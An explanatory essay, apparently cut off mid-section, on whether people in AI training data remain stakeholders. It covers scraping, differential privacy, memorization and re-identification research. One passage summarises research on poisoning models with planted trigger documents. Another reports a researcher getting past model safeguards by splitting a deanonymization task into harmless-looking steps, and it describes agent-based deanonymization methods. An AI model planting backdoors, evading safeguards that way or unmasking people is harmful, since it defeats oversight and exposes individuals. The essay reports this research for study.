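# Are People Whose Data Trained a Model Stakeholders in Its Later Behavior?

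## From a person's data to a model's behavior: the question and its terms

Training-data subjects are living people whose personal information was in the material a developer used to train an AI model. For the largest models there may be billions of them, because developers train on text, images and conversations gathered from across the internet. Some of these people wrote the material and others only appear in it, and most never heard from the developer. Once in use, the model answers questions, drafts letters and helps employers and banks sort applicants. The people in its training data usually have no say in how it does these things. Whether they should have one depends partly on the factual question of whether anything still connects them to the finished model.

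Developers commonly say that little or nothing connects a person's data to a model's later behavior. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company's models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on" and that training only adjusts a model's numbers slightly to reflect patterns. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says much the same about Claude and adds that the company separates users' chats from their user IDs before using them. This position combines two claims, that anonymization cuts the connection before training starts and that training itself cuts it.

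### One person's data on its way into a model

Hanne Myrvik, an invented person, drives a school bus in a small Norwegian ferry town. At 41 she had two seizures, and a neurologist diagnosed epilepsy. Under the handle "busmor" she wrote a long post on a public patients' forum, asking how others had told their employers and mentioning that her brother has the same illness. The local newspaper already had a photo of her online, with her name and bus route in the caption. Later she asked a chatbot to help her write to her manager about a desk job. The draft was good, so she pressed the thumbs-up button.

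The post and the photo reach a developer through scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Hanne doesn't know about it, which is common according to the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route a picture takes. An archiving organization copies the newspaper's site along with much of the rest of the web. A dataset curator extracts the image addresses and captions from the archive into a table, and developers download the pictures from those addresses and train on them. CommonPool, the public dataset the paper describes, has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from archive snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Telling crawlers to stay away today doesn't remove the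 newspaper's pages from a 2019 snapshot.

The chat reaches the training data more directly, from the company's own logs. Consumer services let users opt out of training, but Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, point out that at OpenAI a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training even when the user has opted out. Anthropic also lists the feedback button as one of the ways a chat can be used for training.

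The next step is cleaning the data. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes a sequence in which the company excludes sites that mainly collect personal details, removes duplicates, and runs a tool that masks personal information but keeps the surrounding context. CommonPool's curators ran a face detector, and their download script blurs the detected faces unless the person downloading turns blurring off. Suppose all of this works as intended on Hanne's data. Her handle is gone from the post, her face is blurred, and her chat no longer contains her email address. The caption still contains her name, because blurring changes only the picture. The post still describes a 41-year-old woman who drives a school bus in a ferry town and has epilepsy, as does her brother.

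Privacy specialists use separate words for a thorough and a partial job. Anonymization means changing data so that no one can identify the people in it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymization means replacing names with codes or handles while the rest of the record stays linkable to the person. Hanne's post is at best pseudonymous, since half the town could name her from it. Working out who a nameless record is about, usually by matching it with other data, is re-identification. (The legal boundary may itself shift: White, in *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, reports that the European Commission's proposed reforms could change the EU's definition of personal data.)

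Then the developer trains the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that computes with them. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During pre-training, the long first stage, the software gives the model a stretch of text and has it compute a probability for every possible next word. The software then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. When the text is Hanne's "the neurologist says I can't drive for a ...", the model may give the actual next word, "year", a modest probability, which the software then raises slightly. Each adjustment is spread over billions of weights, and the same weights are also adjusted for everything else in the training set. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this process involves billions or trillions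 of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalize the others. Hanne's approved letter to her manager could be used at this stage. The developer then deploys the model by connecting it to a chat window, filters and often web search, and opening the system to the public. Some developers also release the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. When a stranger in another country types a question, the model computes its answer using weights that Hanne's post helped set, though only by a minute amount.

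The developers' statement is right in the sense that the model contains no file with her post in it, but someone might still be able to get the post back out. Memorization means storing particular training content in a recoverable form, however scattered, and extraction means recovering that content through the model's outputs or from its weights. OpenAI compares its model to a teacher who explains ideas after long study without reciting the books, but teachers also know a few poems by heart. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers may sometimes include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, and Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training material. That training may be only a precaution, but it suggests that some of the data could be recovered.

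### Writers, people described, and users

"Hanne's data" is a loose phrase. She wrote the forum post, which is about her and her brother, who wrote none of it. She appears in the newspaper photograph, but a photographer took it and probably owns it or sold it, and the newspaper put it online. In the chat, she is the company's customer, whether or not she pays, but the manager she names and describes is not. In European law, a data subject is the person whom data is about and who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly, regardless of who wrote it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar line between the creators of language data, who may hold commercial rights in their work, and the people the data represents, for whom the concern is how it depicts them and whether they agreed.

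People in these roles have different means of control. A user has a training setting, a website owner can post instructions to crawlers, and an author may have copyright. The brother has none of these. He can send a developer a request or an objection under privacy law, but he must first suspect that he is in the data, and he may never have seen the post. OpenAI also asks people who make such requests for names, web addresses or examples of outputs. Mireshghallah and Li call people in his position bystanders.

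### Three ways a person could still be connected

The connection people tend to think of first is exposure, where the model reveals or asserts something about a particular person. For example, a stranger types Hanne's name and town, and the model mentions her epilepsy, or says she lost her licence after a crash that never happened. Researchers can look for exposure by trying to extract known training records, or by asking a model about real people and checking the answers. They can also use membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in the training data and may work even when the text can't be extracted. Regulators and courts also make findings in response to complaints about particular products.

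Anyone using such evidence has to check where the model's answer came from. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish a model that acts as a data store, reproducing its training data, from one that acts as a search engine, gathering scattered facts from the live web. A model can also act as an inference engine, deducing an age, a place or an illness from a few harmless details in a question. This is called attribute inference, and it works just as well on people who were never in the training data. If a chatbot with web search names Hanne's illness, that is bad for Hanne, but it doesn't prove that the model's weights contain the information. A clean test turns the search off and ideally compares the model with one that wasn't trained on her post.

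Influence means that the model behaves differently because her data was in the training set. The difference need not involve any fact about her. For example, the model may have become a little better at drafting letters about illness and work, or picked up a turn of phrase from the forum. The direct test is to train the model twice, with and without her data, keep everything else the same, and compare the two versions' behavior. Nobody does this with a leading system to measure one bus driver's influence, because developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers instead train small models, plant artificial records and look for their effects, or calculate mathematical limits on what one record can change. Experiments in deleting data from a trained model are also relevant to influence, because deletion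 has to undo whatever the data did.

The developers do not deny that a person's data influences the model. OpenAI's sentence about weights that shift slightly describes that influence. Its size remains an open question. One person's data may sometimes have a noticeable effect on the model's behavior, or only the combined data of a group may, such as everyone who posted on the epilepsy forum.

A group effect is an effect the model has on people like Hanne. Suppose a bus company uses a model to rank job applications, and the model ranks applicants lower if they mention epilepsy. The model has no record of Hanne and doesn't need one to do this. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) distinguishes data-subjects from decision-subjects, using the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The data-subjects are past borrowers, whose records the system learned its correlations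 from, and the decision-subject is the current applicant. One person can be both, but often isn't. Researchers can test for a group effect by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether they mention epilepsy. A gap in the rankings would show how the model treats the group, but finding out whether the forum posts caused the gap would require comparing models trained with and without them. The gap would matter equally to someone with epilepsy who has never been online.

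Removing names from the data is a remedy for exposure. It doesn't address influence or group effects, because an anonymous post still trains the model. It can also make influence untraceable, so that nobody could find Hanne to tell her about it, consult her or pay her. The claim that anonymization or training ends a person's connection to a model is therefore plausible only for exposure, and even there it needs testing against real models and data.

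### What "stakeholder" can mean

The word "stakeholder" came into management theory in 1984 with R. Edward Freeman, who used it for the people a company must take into account. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) set out a wide and a narrow definition from that tradition. The wide one includes everyone who can affect the organization's purpose or be affected by it. The OECD's Recommendation on AI similarly counts everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly. Hanne easily meets these broad definitions, but so does nearly everyone else, and Ajmani and colleagues ask whether public AI systems make everyone a stakeholder.

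The narrow definition covers those whose support the organization needs in order to exist. It treats stakeholders as contributors, which fits training-data subjects awkwardly. The model could not exist without them as a group, but leaving out Hanne alone would produce a model that hardly anyone could tell from the original. Ajmani and colleagues place people like her among "secondary" stakeholders, who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them.

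A stakeholder can also be someone whose rights the system may infringe. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) treats every individual as a rights-holder and focuses impact assessments mainly on the people a project may harm. In this sense, Hanne's brother has a stake even though he didn't deliberately contribute anything, and so does a rejected job applicant whose data no developer ever used.

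In its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) names people like Hanne, whose private data trains AI systems, as an example of stakeholders. It asks companies to let stakeholders give input before major decisions that may affect them. But it groups these people with data workers in the development phase, and its examples for after deployment are other people, such as workers monitored by an AI system. The examples are not a complete list, and they leave open whether Hanne still has a stake once the model is running.

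A lasting link also doesn't by itself mean that anyone owes Hanne a say. A dictionary editor who learns a word's meaning from a thousand newspaper sentences is influenced by the reporters who wrote them, but doesn't give them a vote on the definition. Jernite and colleagues list privacy, consent, a fair share of the rewards and participation as separate values, and a company could honor some without the others. It could correct its model's output about Hanne without consulting her, or pay the forum's members without giving them any part in its decisions. An oversight role is a recognized power to be informed, consulted or represented, or to object or decide, about a model in use. Showing that Hanne should have such a role takes a further argument about what the model does to her or what its makers took from her, and the conclusion may differ for exposure, influence and group effects.

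## Theory: how much one person's data can change a model

The influence of a record, such as Hanne's forum post, is the difference between the model trained with it and the model trained without it. But training software usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Researchers therefore compare probabilities, meaning how often the model gives a certain answer over many runs with the post and over many runs without it.

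A record can influence the model's behavior on the record itself or on other material, which *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, calls self-influence and cross-influence. Hanne's sentence about not driving has self-influence if it made the model better at completing that sentence, and cross-influence if it changed the model's answer to a stranger's question about seizures and driving licences. According to the review, models probably memorize all the rare examples in their data, but only some of those examples affect the model's answers about anything else.

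Theorists can prove an upper limit on how much any one record influences a model, provided the developer trains the model in a particular way. No such proof exists for models trained in the ordinary way, so researchers have to estimate the influence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, present it as a promise from whoever holds the data to each person in it: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise," by letting a study use your data. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *CS 591*, a university course on security and privacy, give the general form of the definition, which for a training procedure reads:

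P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

D is the training data with Hanne's record in it, and D′ is the same data without it. M is the training procedure, including its random choices, so M(D) is the resulting model. S is any set of possible outcomes, for example all the models that answer "epilepsy" when someone asks what illness Hanne has. P is the probability that the resulting model is in S. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) controls how far apart the two probabilities can be. With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so, leaving δ aside, Hanne's record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely. The inequality has to hold for every set of outcomes, for every record, and with D and D′ swapped.

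*Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2017) calls the computation without a person's data that person's "opt-out scenario". Ideally, the real result would match it exactly, which means setting ε to zero. But everyone else in the data is entitled to the same protection, and a result that depended on nobody's data would be useless. So ε has to be above zero, and the paper suggests a value between about 1/1000 and 1. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a 2023 draft of its guidelines that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. It also said that many real deployments had used values up to 20, and that experiments at the high end did not always find meaningful privacy.

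The δ (delta) allows for rare failures, but one of those failures can expose a person's entire record. NIST gives the example of a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This satisfies the definition as long as δ is greater than 1/n. Nissim and colleagues give one in a billion as an example of a suitably small δ, which is safe for a survey of a few thousand people but would be too large for CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs.

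To train a model this way, developers change the step that adjusts its weights. As *A glossary of differential privacy terms* explains, the software caps the size of each adjustment and then adds random noise to it. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model. Ordinary training does neither, so its developers can't quote an ε, even if they believe each person's influence is small.

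### A worked example

Set δ to zero, and suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the developer did or didn't use Hanne's record. The observer then examines the model as closely as they like. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio: how probable this model was with her record, divided by how probable it was without. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. Even odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are at most e^ε to 1, which as a probability is

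e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This comes to 52.5% at ε = 0.1, barely above the 50% the observer started with, and to 88% at ε = 2.

Now suppose that the limit applies to single records and that Hanne appears in five of them: her post, two replies further down the thread, a copy of the post on another site, and the newspaper caption. Removing one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all five, one after another, can change it by a factor of up to e^(5ε). If ε is 2, the limit for Hanne as a person is 5ε = 10, which allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

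| ε per record | Highest certainty, one record | Highest certainty, five records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.995% |

These percentages are upper limits, and a real observer may fall far short of them. They also depend on the observer's initial estimate. If ε is 2 and Hanne has one record, an observer who starts out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that she is in the data can reach only 0.7%. If she has five records, the same observer can reach almost 96%. The guarantee then gives her almost no protection, though the developer could still truthfully advertise an ε of 2.

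### What counts as one record

NIST calls what the limit covers the unit of privacy, and considers it in many ways more important than ε. Its example is a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the limit hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Similarly, protecting single readings from an electricity meter can leave the household's habits visible.

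For a language model, the smallest practical unit is a text sequence, one of the fixed-length pieces the software cuts documents into. A long post may fill several sequences, and the limit covers each one separately. If the unit is a document, the limit covers Hanne's whole post but not her replies or the copy on another site. The unit must be a person for ε to mean what Hanne would probably take it to mean, that the model would have turned out about the same if she had never been in the data.

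Protecting all of a person's data, rather than single records, requires knowing which records are theirs. A chatbot company can group chats by account and limit how many it keeps from each user. NIST describes this method, though it needs more noise for the same ε. A developer working from a web scrape has no such identifier, and nothing in the data links "busmor" to the woman in the newspaper caption. Removing names can make this stronger protection even harder to provide, because once the cleaning software has removed the handle, nothing links her posts to each other either.

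Grouping by author also puts Hanne's brother's epilepsy under her name, because she wrote the post. If a cousin mentions it elsewhere, the information about him is split between two people's units, and he has no unit of his own.

NIST notes that the ε values of separate analyses of the same data add up, so ten analyses at 0.1 each total 1. The total grows in the same way when a developer trains a new model on the same posts every year.

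### Learning that smoking causes cancer

Dwork and Roth's standard example is a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads it and raises a smoker's premium. The smoker may be worse off, or may be better off after deciding to quit. Under differential privacy, neither outcome is a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without this smoker's record. Nissim and colleagues add that people can't expect more protection than opting out would provide, since they can't stop others from taking part in research.

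Suppose a developer trains a model with a small ε and with the person as the unit. The model can still learn from thousands of posts that people with epilepsy often have to stop driving. When the bus company uses the model to rank applicants, Hanne's application drops just as far as it would have if she had never posted. Opting out doesn't help her, and it wouldn't help much if a few dozen other forum members opted out too.

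The arithmetic that weakened the limit for five records removes it in practice for a large group. For 2,000 people at an ε of 0.1, the exponent is 200, and e^200 is too large to be a meaningful limit. The definition is meant to allow this, because a model that groups couldn't change couldn't learn anything. A developer who can prove a small ε per person has good grounds for telling Hanne that her own data made little difference. But the proof has no bearing on how the model treats people with epilepsy, or on whether they should have any say in that treatment.

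### Why accuracy can depend on single examples

If individual records hardly mattered, developers could impose a strict limit at little cost. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some kinds of data the cost is substantial. His setting is classification, in which a model learns to attach labels to examples, such as "bird" to a photograph. He measures memorization with the same comparison that defines influence:

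mem = P[correct label, trained with the example] − P[correct label, trained without it]

If a model labels a photo correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the label's memorization score is 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

The argument starts from the observation that a category like "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, which differ in species, camera angle and background. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a training set of n examples, many rare subgroups will therefore appear exactly once. Some have a true frequency of around 1 in n, so they will probably appear again when people use the model, and memorizing the single example helps. Others will practically never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. If the learning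 procedure ignores all the single examples, the model will fail on the rare cases that do recur, which together are common enough to matter. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorize every single example, including the useless ones.

Feldman quantifies this for a distribution in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples appear only once. A procedure that doesn't fit those samples well has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

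The result assumes that subgroup frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution and that the learning procedure doesn't know them in advance. It also assumes that the procedure can't infer the rare label from the rest of the data, and that fitting one member of a subgroup helps with the others. These conditions may hold only partly for Hanne's post. Hers may be the only account in the data of a bus driver with epilepsy asking for a desk job, and a model that retained it would give the next such driver a better answer. But a model could also combine general advice about epilepsy with ordinary letters about changing jobs, and then it wouldn't need her post. Memorizing a label also involves retaining much less than memorizing a text. The basic argument doesn't require the model to retain details about her town or her brother, although Feldman cites later work showing that for some data distributions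 the best accuracy does require retaining information about entire examples.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports further theoretical support for the argument but finds it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features. The best direct evidence comes from follow-up experiments that Feldman describes, in which he and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from standard image datasets significantly lowered the accuracy of the resulting models. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's success on the test image depended on having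 trained on the other.

If Feldman is right, limiting each person's influence on a model reduces accuracy most for people in small groups. He cites models trained with differential privacy that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.2% without it, and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, against 92.8%. The errors are mainly on unusual examples, and he uses his theory to explain why other researchers found larger losses in accuracy for less well represented groups. Because Hanne's circumstances are rare, her post is more likely than most to affect the model. A limit strict enough to prevent that could also make the model worse at helping someone in her circumstances.

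### Estimating influence in trained models

Retraining a large model once for every record would cost far too much. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers instead train fewer models, each without a whole subset of the data. They then compare how models trained with and without a given example handle it.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate from the finished model what would have happened without a record z:

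change in behavior ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the behavior of interest, such as the probability of a particular answer, and n is the number of training records. The term ∇L(z) describes how the record pushes on each weight, and ∇f describes how sensitive the behavior is to each weight. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the weights, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the record's push into a change in the weights. A record matters most when it pushes on weights that the behavior depends on and that the other data constrains only weakly. Most records matter very little because of the factor 1/n.

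The estimate's accuracy depends on several approximations. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion-by-billion table, and researchers have to substitute something simpler. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would improve the fit, but developers often stop large training runs before then. Finally, the formula treats removing data as a very small change, which is reasonable for one post but doubtful for a whole forum.

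*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used influence functions for the first systematic test of Feldman's theory on language tasks. As in the image experiments, the most strongly memorized examples tended to be atypical, and removing them hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But these were classification tasks, which are much simpler than the open-ended writing a chatbot does.

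Membership inference gives a rougher indication, since a test can detect a record only if the record changed the model. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report that under careful conditions the existing tests did no better than random guessing on pre-training data. They say this is because training typically uses each item only once and the variety of the other data weakens its effect. The tests worked much better on fine-tuning data, where there are fewer examples and training often repeats them several times. So the letter Hanne approved with a thumbs-up may have left a clearer mark than her forum post, even though the post is far more personal. Tests also became more reliable when researchers combined weak signals from many sentences in a document or from whole collections. Failing to detect a single item doesn't prove that it had no influence, and Du and colleagues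 note that tests that train hundreds of comparison models do better, though they need more computation.

### When a few documents are enough

The dilution argument has an exception. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to change a model's behavior. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained models of very different sizes from scratch and found that a small, roughly constant number of planted documents was enough for all of them, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

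The planted behavior was simple, though, since the model only had to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect in a related experiment, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behavior would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for still larger models or more complex behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that it may not hold for complex behavior. A more elaborate planted behavior barely appeared in that experiment even with far more documents, although this was a single run on one model.

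Training data can also shift the opinions a model expresses. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with repeated comments that favored one company over a competitor. The models came to favor that company too. After fine-tuning on clean data, the larger of these models kept proportionally less of the preference than the smaller ones.

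Coordinated text can therefore change a model far more than its volume would suggest. This undermines the argument that a text can't matter because it makes up only a billionth of the training data. But Hanne's post is very unlike the planted documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, every planted document taught the same association with a deliberately distinctive phrase, so training on ordinary text did little to undo it. Hanne wrote one post, in ordinary words, on a subject that thousands of other people also write about, and training on their posts changes the same weights in different ways. Even the planted documents had no reliable effect when there were too few of them.

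The closest everyday equivalent would be a false story about Hanne that hundreds of websites copied. Her name is rare, the copies would all agree, and little else in the data would contradict them. None of these experiments tested such a case, but it resembles the planted text much more than her own post does. If hundreds of members of the epilepsy forum gave the same unusual advice, they might together have a noticeable effect on the model, even if removing any one person's posts would barely change it.

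## Re-identification experiments: finding people in data without names

The developers argue in part that cleaning the data cuts a person's connection to it before training starts. Researchers can test this without training a model by trying to identify people in data that has no names in it. They have been doing this for more than 25 years, and language models have recently made it much cheaper.

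### Birth dates, film ratings and phone masts

In the 1990s many American states collected hospital records and passed them on to researchers and companies without the patients' names, but often with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list included the same three facts with each voter's name and address, so anyone could look for a voter who matched a patient on all three. Using census figures, Sweeney estimated that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) were probably unique in their combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex.

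The Cambridge list helps explain the high figure. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, but the list had only 54,805 voters. If every combination had been equally likely, about 86% of voters would have shared theirs with no one. Less precise locations protect people better. Sweeney's estimate falls to 53% when the town replaces the ZIP code, and to 18% when the county does.

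Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63%. To name a person whose details are unique, a searcher also needs a second source that lists the same details beside a name. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test by Sweeney's team on volunteers who had shared their DNA data, 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team matched names to 241 of the 579 (42%), and 97% of those names were correct, counting nicknames as matches.

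In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names, kept the ratings and dates, and told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that a searcher who knew a little about someone's viewing could find that person's record. Their method scores every record by how well it agrees with what the searcher knows, giving more weight to rarely rated films. It reports a match only if the best score is clearly ahead of the second-best. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate only to within two weeks, the method singled out 99% of the records. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

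Their evidence from real public data was weaker. They tested a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found strong matches for two. One of the matched records contained strong opinions about political and religious films that the user had not rated publicly. Nobody confirmed the matches, but both records matched far better than the next best candidate, which happened with almost none of the other users. Narayanan and Shmatikov called this a proof of concept and drew no conclusion about how many IMDb users a searcher could identify.

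Movements are even more distinctive than film tastes. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone data that located 1.5 million people hourly by their nearest mast. Four points in time and place singled out 95% of them. Critics argued that the size of such datasets exaggerated the risk, and one estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique among 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on a million people and found that four points still singled out 98%. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the figure for 60 million people would be 93%. The minimum they could prove was only 22%, but it rises to 87% with a fifth point. Results also vary by place. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone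 users, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

### How ordinary facts single someone out

A single postal code, film rating or phone mast matches many people, but each further fact leaves fewer who fit them all. Narayanan and Shmatikov measure this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Finding one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits, because 2^19 is about 524,000. Where two ratings and their dates didn't single out a subscriber, they still narrowed the search to roughly eight candidates, leaving about 3 bits to find.

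Hanne's post doesn't name her town, but it mentions a ferry. Suppose Norway has a hundred ferry towns with 3,000 people each. Of those 300,000 people, about 2,000 are women of 41. If one in 500 of these women drives a school bus, four are left. Epilepsy affects fewer than one person in a hundred, so Hanne is almost certainly the only one of the four who has it. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the facts are unrelated. Sweeney warns that nobody can predict how rare a combination of facts is from how common each fact is.

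A stranger who has narrowed the details to one person still needs a name. The newspaper caption gives one, and the bus and the ferry town link it to the post. The caption doesn't mention epilepsy, so from these two sources alone the stranger might be unsure whether the post is about her or one of the three others, but a colleague who knows that she stopped driving last winter would be sure it was her.

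### Anthropic's interviews with scientists

The publisher of a table can delete the column of birth dates or round the dates to years, but in free text any sentence might contain the fact that identifies someone. For a long time, the work needed to identify people who wrote under a handle helped keep them anonymous, since somebody had to read their posts, notice the telling details and look them up. A language model with web search can now do that work.

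In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project. One language model picked out the 24 transcripts that discussed a published work. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence. Li manually checked the seven cases with the highest rating and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models had safeguards against such requests, but Li avoided them by dividing the job into steps that each looked harmless.

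Six matches out of 125 is about 5%. A matched paper doesn't always reveal which of its authors gave the interview, but some of the six were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. Li had no list of participants to check the matches against, but the matched papers agreed with the transcripts on methods, timelines and the make-up of the research team. The number may grow as participants publish work that was unfinished when they described it. Exposure could embarrass or harm participants, some of whom had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticized colleagues, or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might not allow.

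Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested at least hiding the dataset temporarily, telling the participants about the risk, and asking for their consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing more.

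The disagreement is about what the participants thought they were agreeing to. Anthropic had not published its full consent process. Li points out that in the interviews with the general workforce, a separate group from the scientists, the AI interviewer promised that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone could reasonably take that to mean anonymity. If the participants did understand the terms, Anthropic broke no promise to them, but it then also concedes in its reply that this kind of redaction doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Presumably, neither the colleagues whom the scientists criticized nor the manager in Hanne's chat agreed to anything. The interview transcripts are much more like the chat logs that companies train on than film ratings are.

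### Matching accounts by the thousand

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) tested far more people and knew who most of them were. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next steps, then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of them correctly, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The same approach identified 9 of 33 scientists in Anthropic's transcripts, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

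Results like these need two measures:

recall = people named correctly / people who have a match to find

precision = people named correctly / all people named

For the Hacker News users, recall is 226 out of 338, or 67%, and precision is 226 out of 251, or 90%. Searchers can raise precision by naming only the matches they are most sure of, but then they find fewer people. So researchers often fix the precision and report the recall a method reaches at that level.

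Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarized the personal details in each account, a quick numerical comparison produced a shortlist, and stronger models chose the best candidate and rated their confidence in it. At 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 4.4% for the numerical comparison alone and 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model compare the candidates.

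The Netflix method was not designed for data about careers and employers, so this comparison favors the new method. Lermen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the original, matching people's comments in one film forum on Reddit to their comments in others. At 99% precision, the older method identified nobody and the new one identified only 2.8% of people. People who had written more were much easier to identify. At 90% precision, the new method identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A person with one long post is therefore much safer than someone with years of comments, unless the post is as specific as Hanne's.

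### When few people have a match

In the test with 89,000 accounts, every LinkedIn profile had a matching account in the pool. A real searcher usually can't assume that a match exists. Suppose a life insurer wants to know which of the 10,000 members of an epilepsy forum are among its customers. Its software correctly names half of the members who are customers. It picks the wrong customer for another 5% of them, and it picks a customer for 5% of the members who aren't customers.

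| Forum members who are customers | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 50% | 9% |

The software is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer correct matches to find, while the number of wrong ones stays the same. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, which in simpler notation is:

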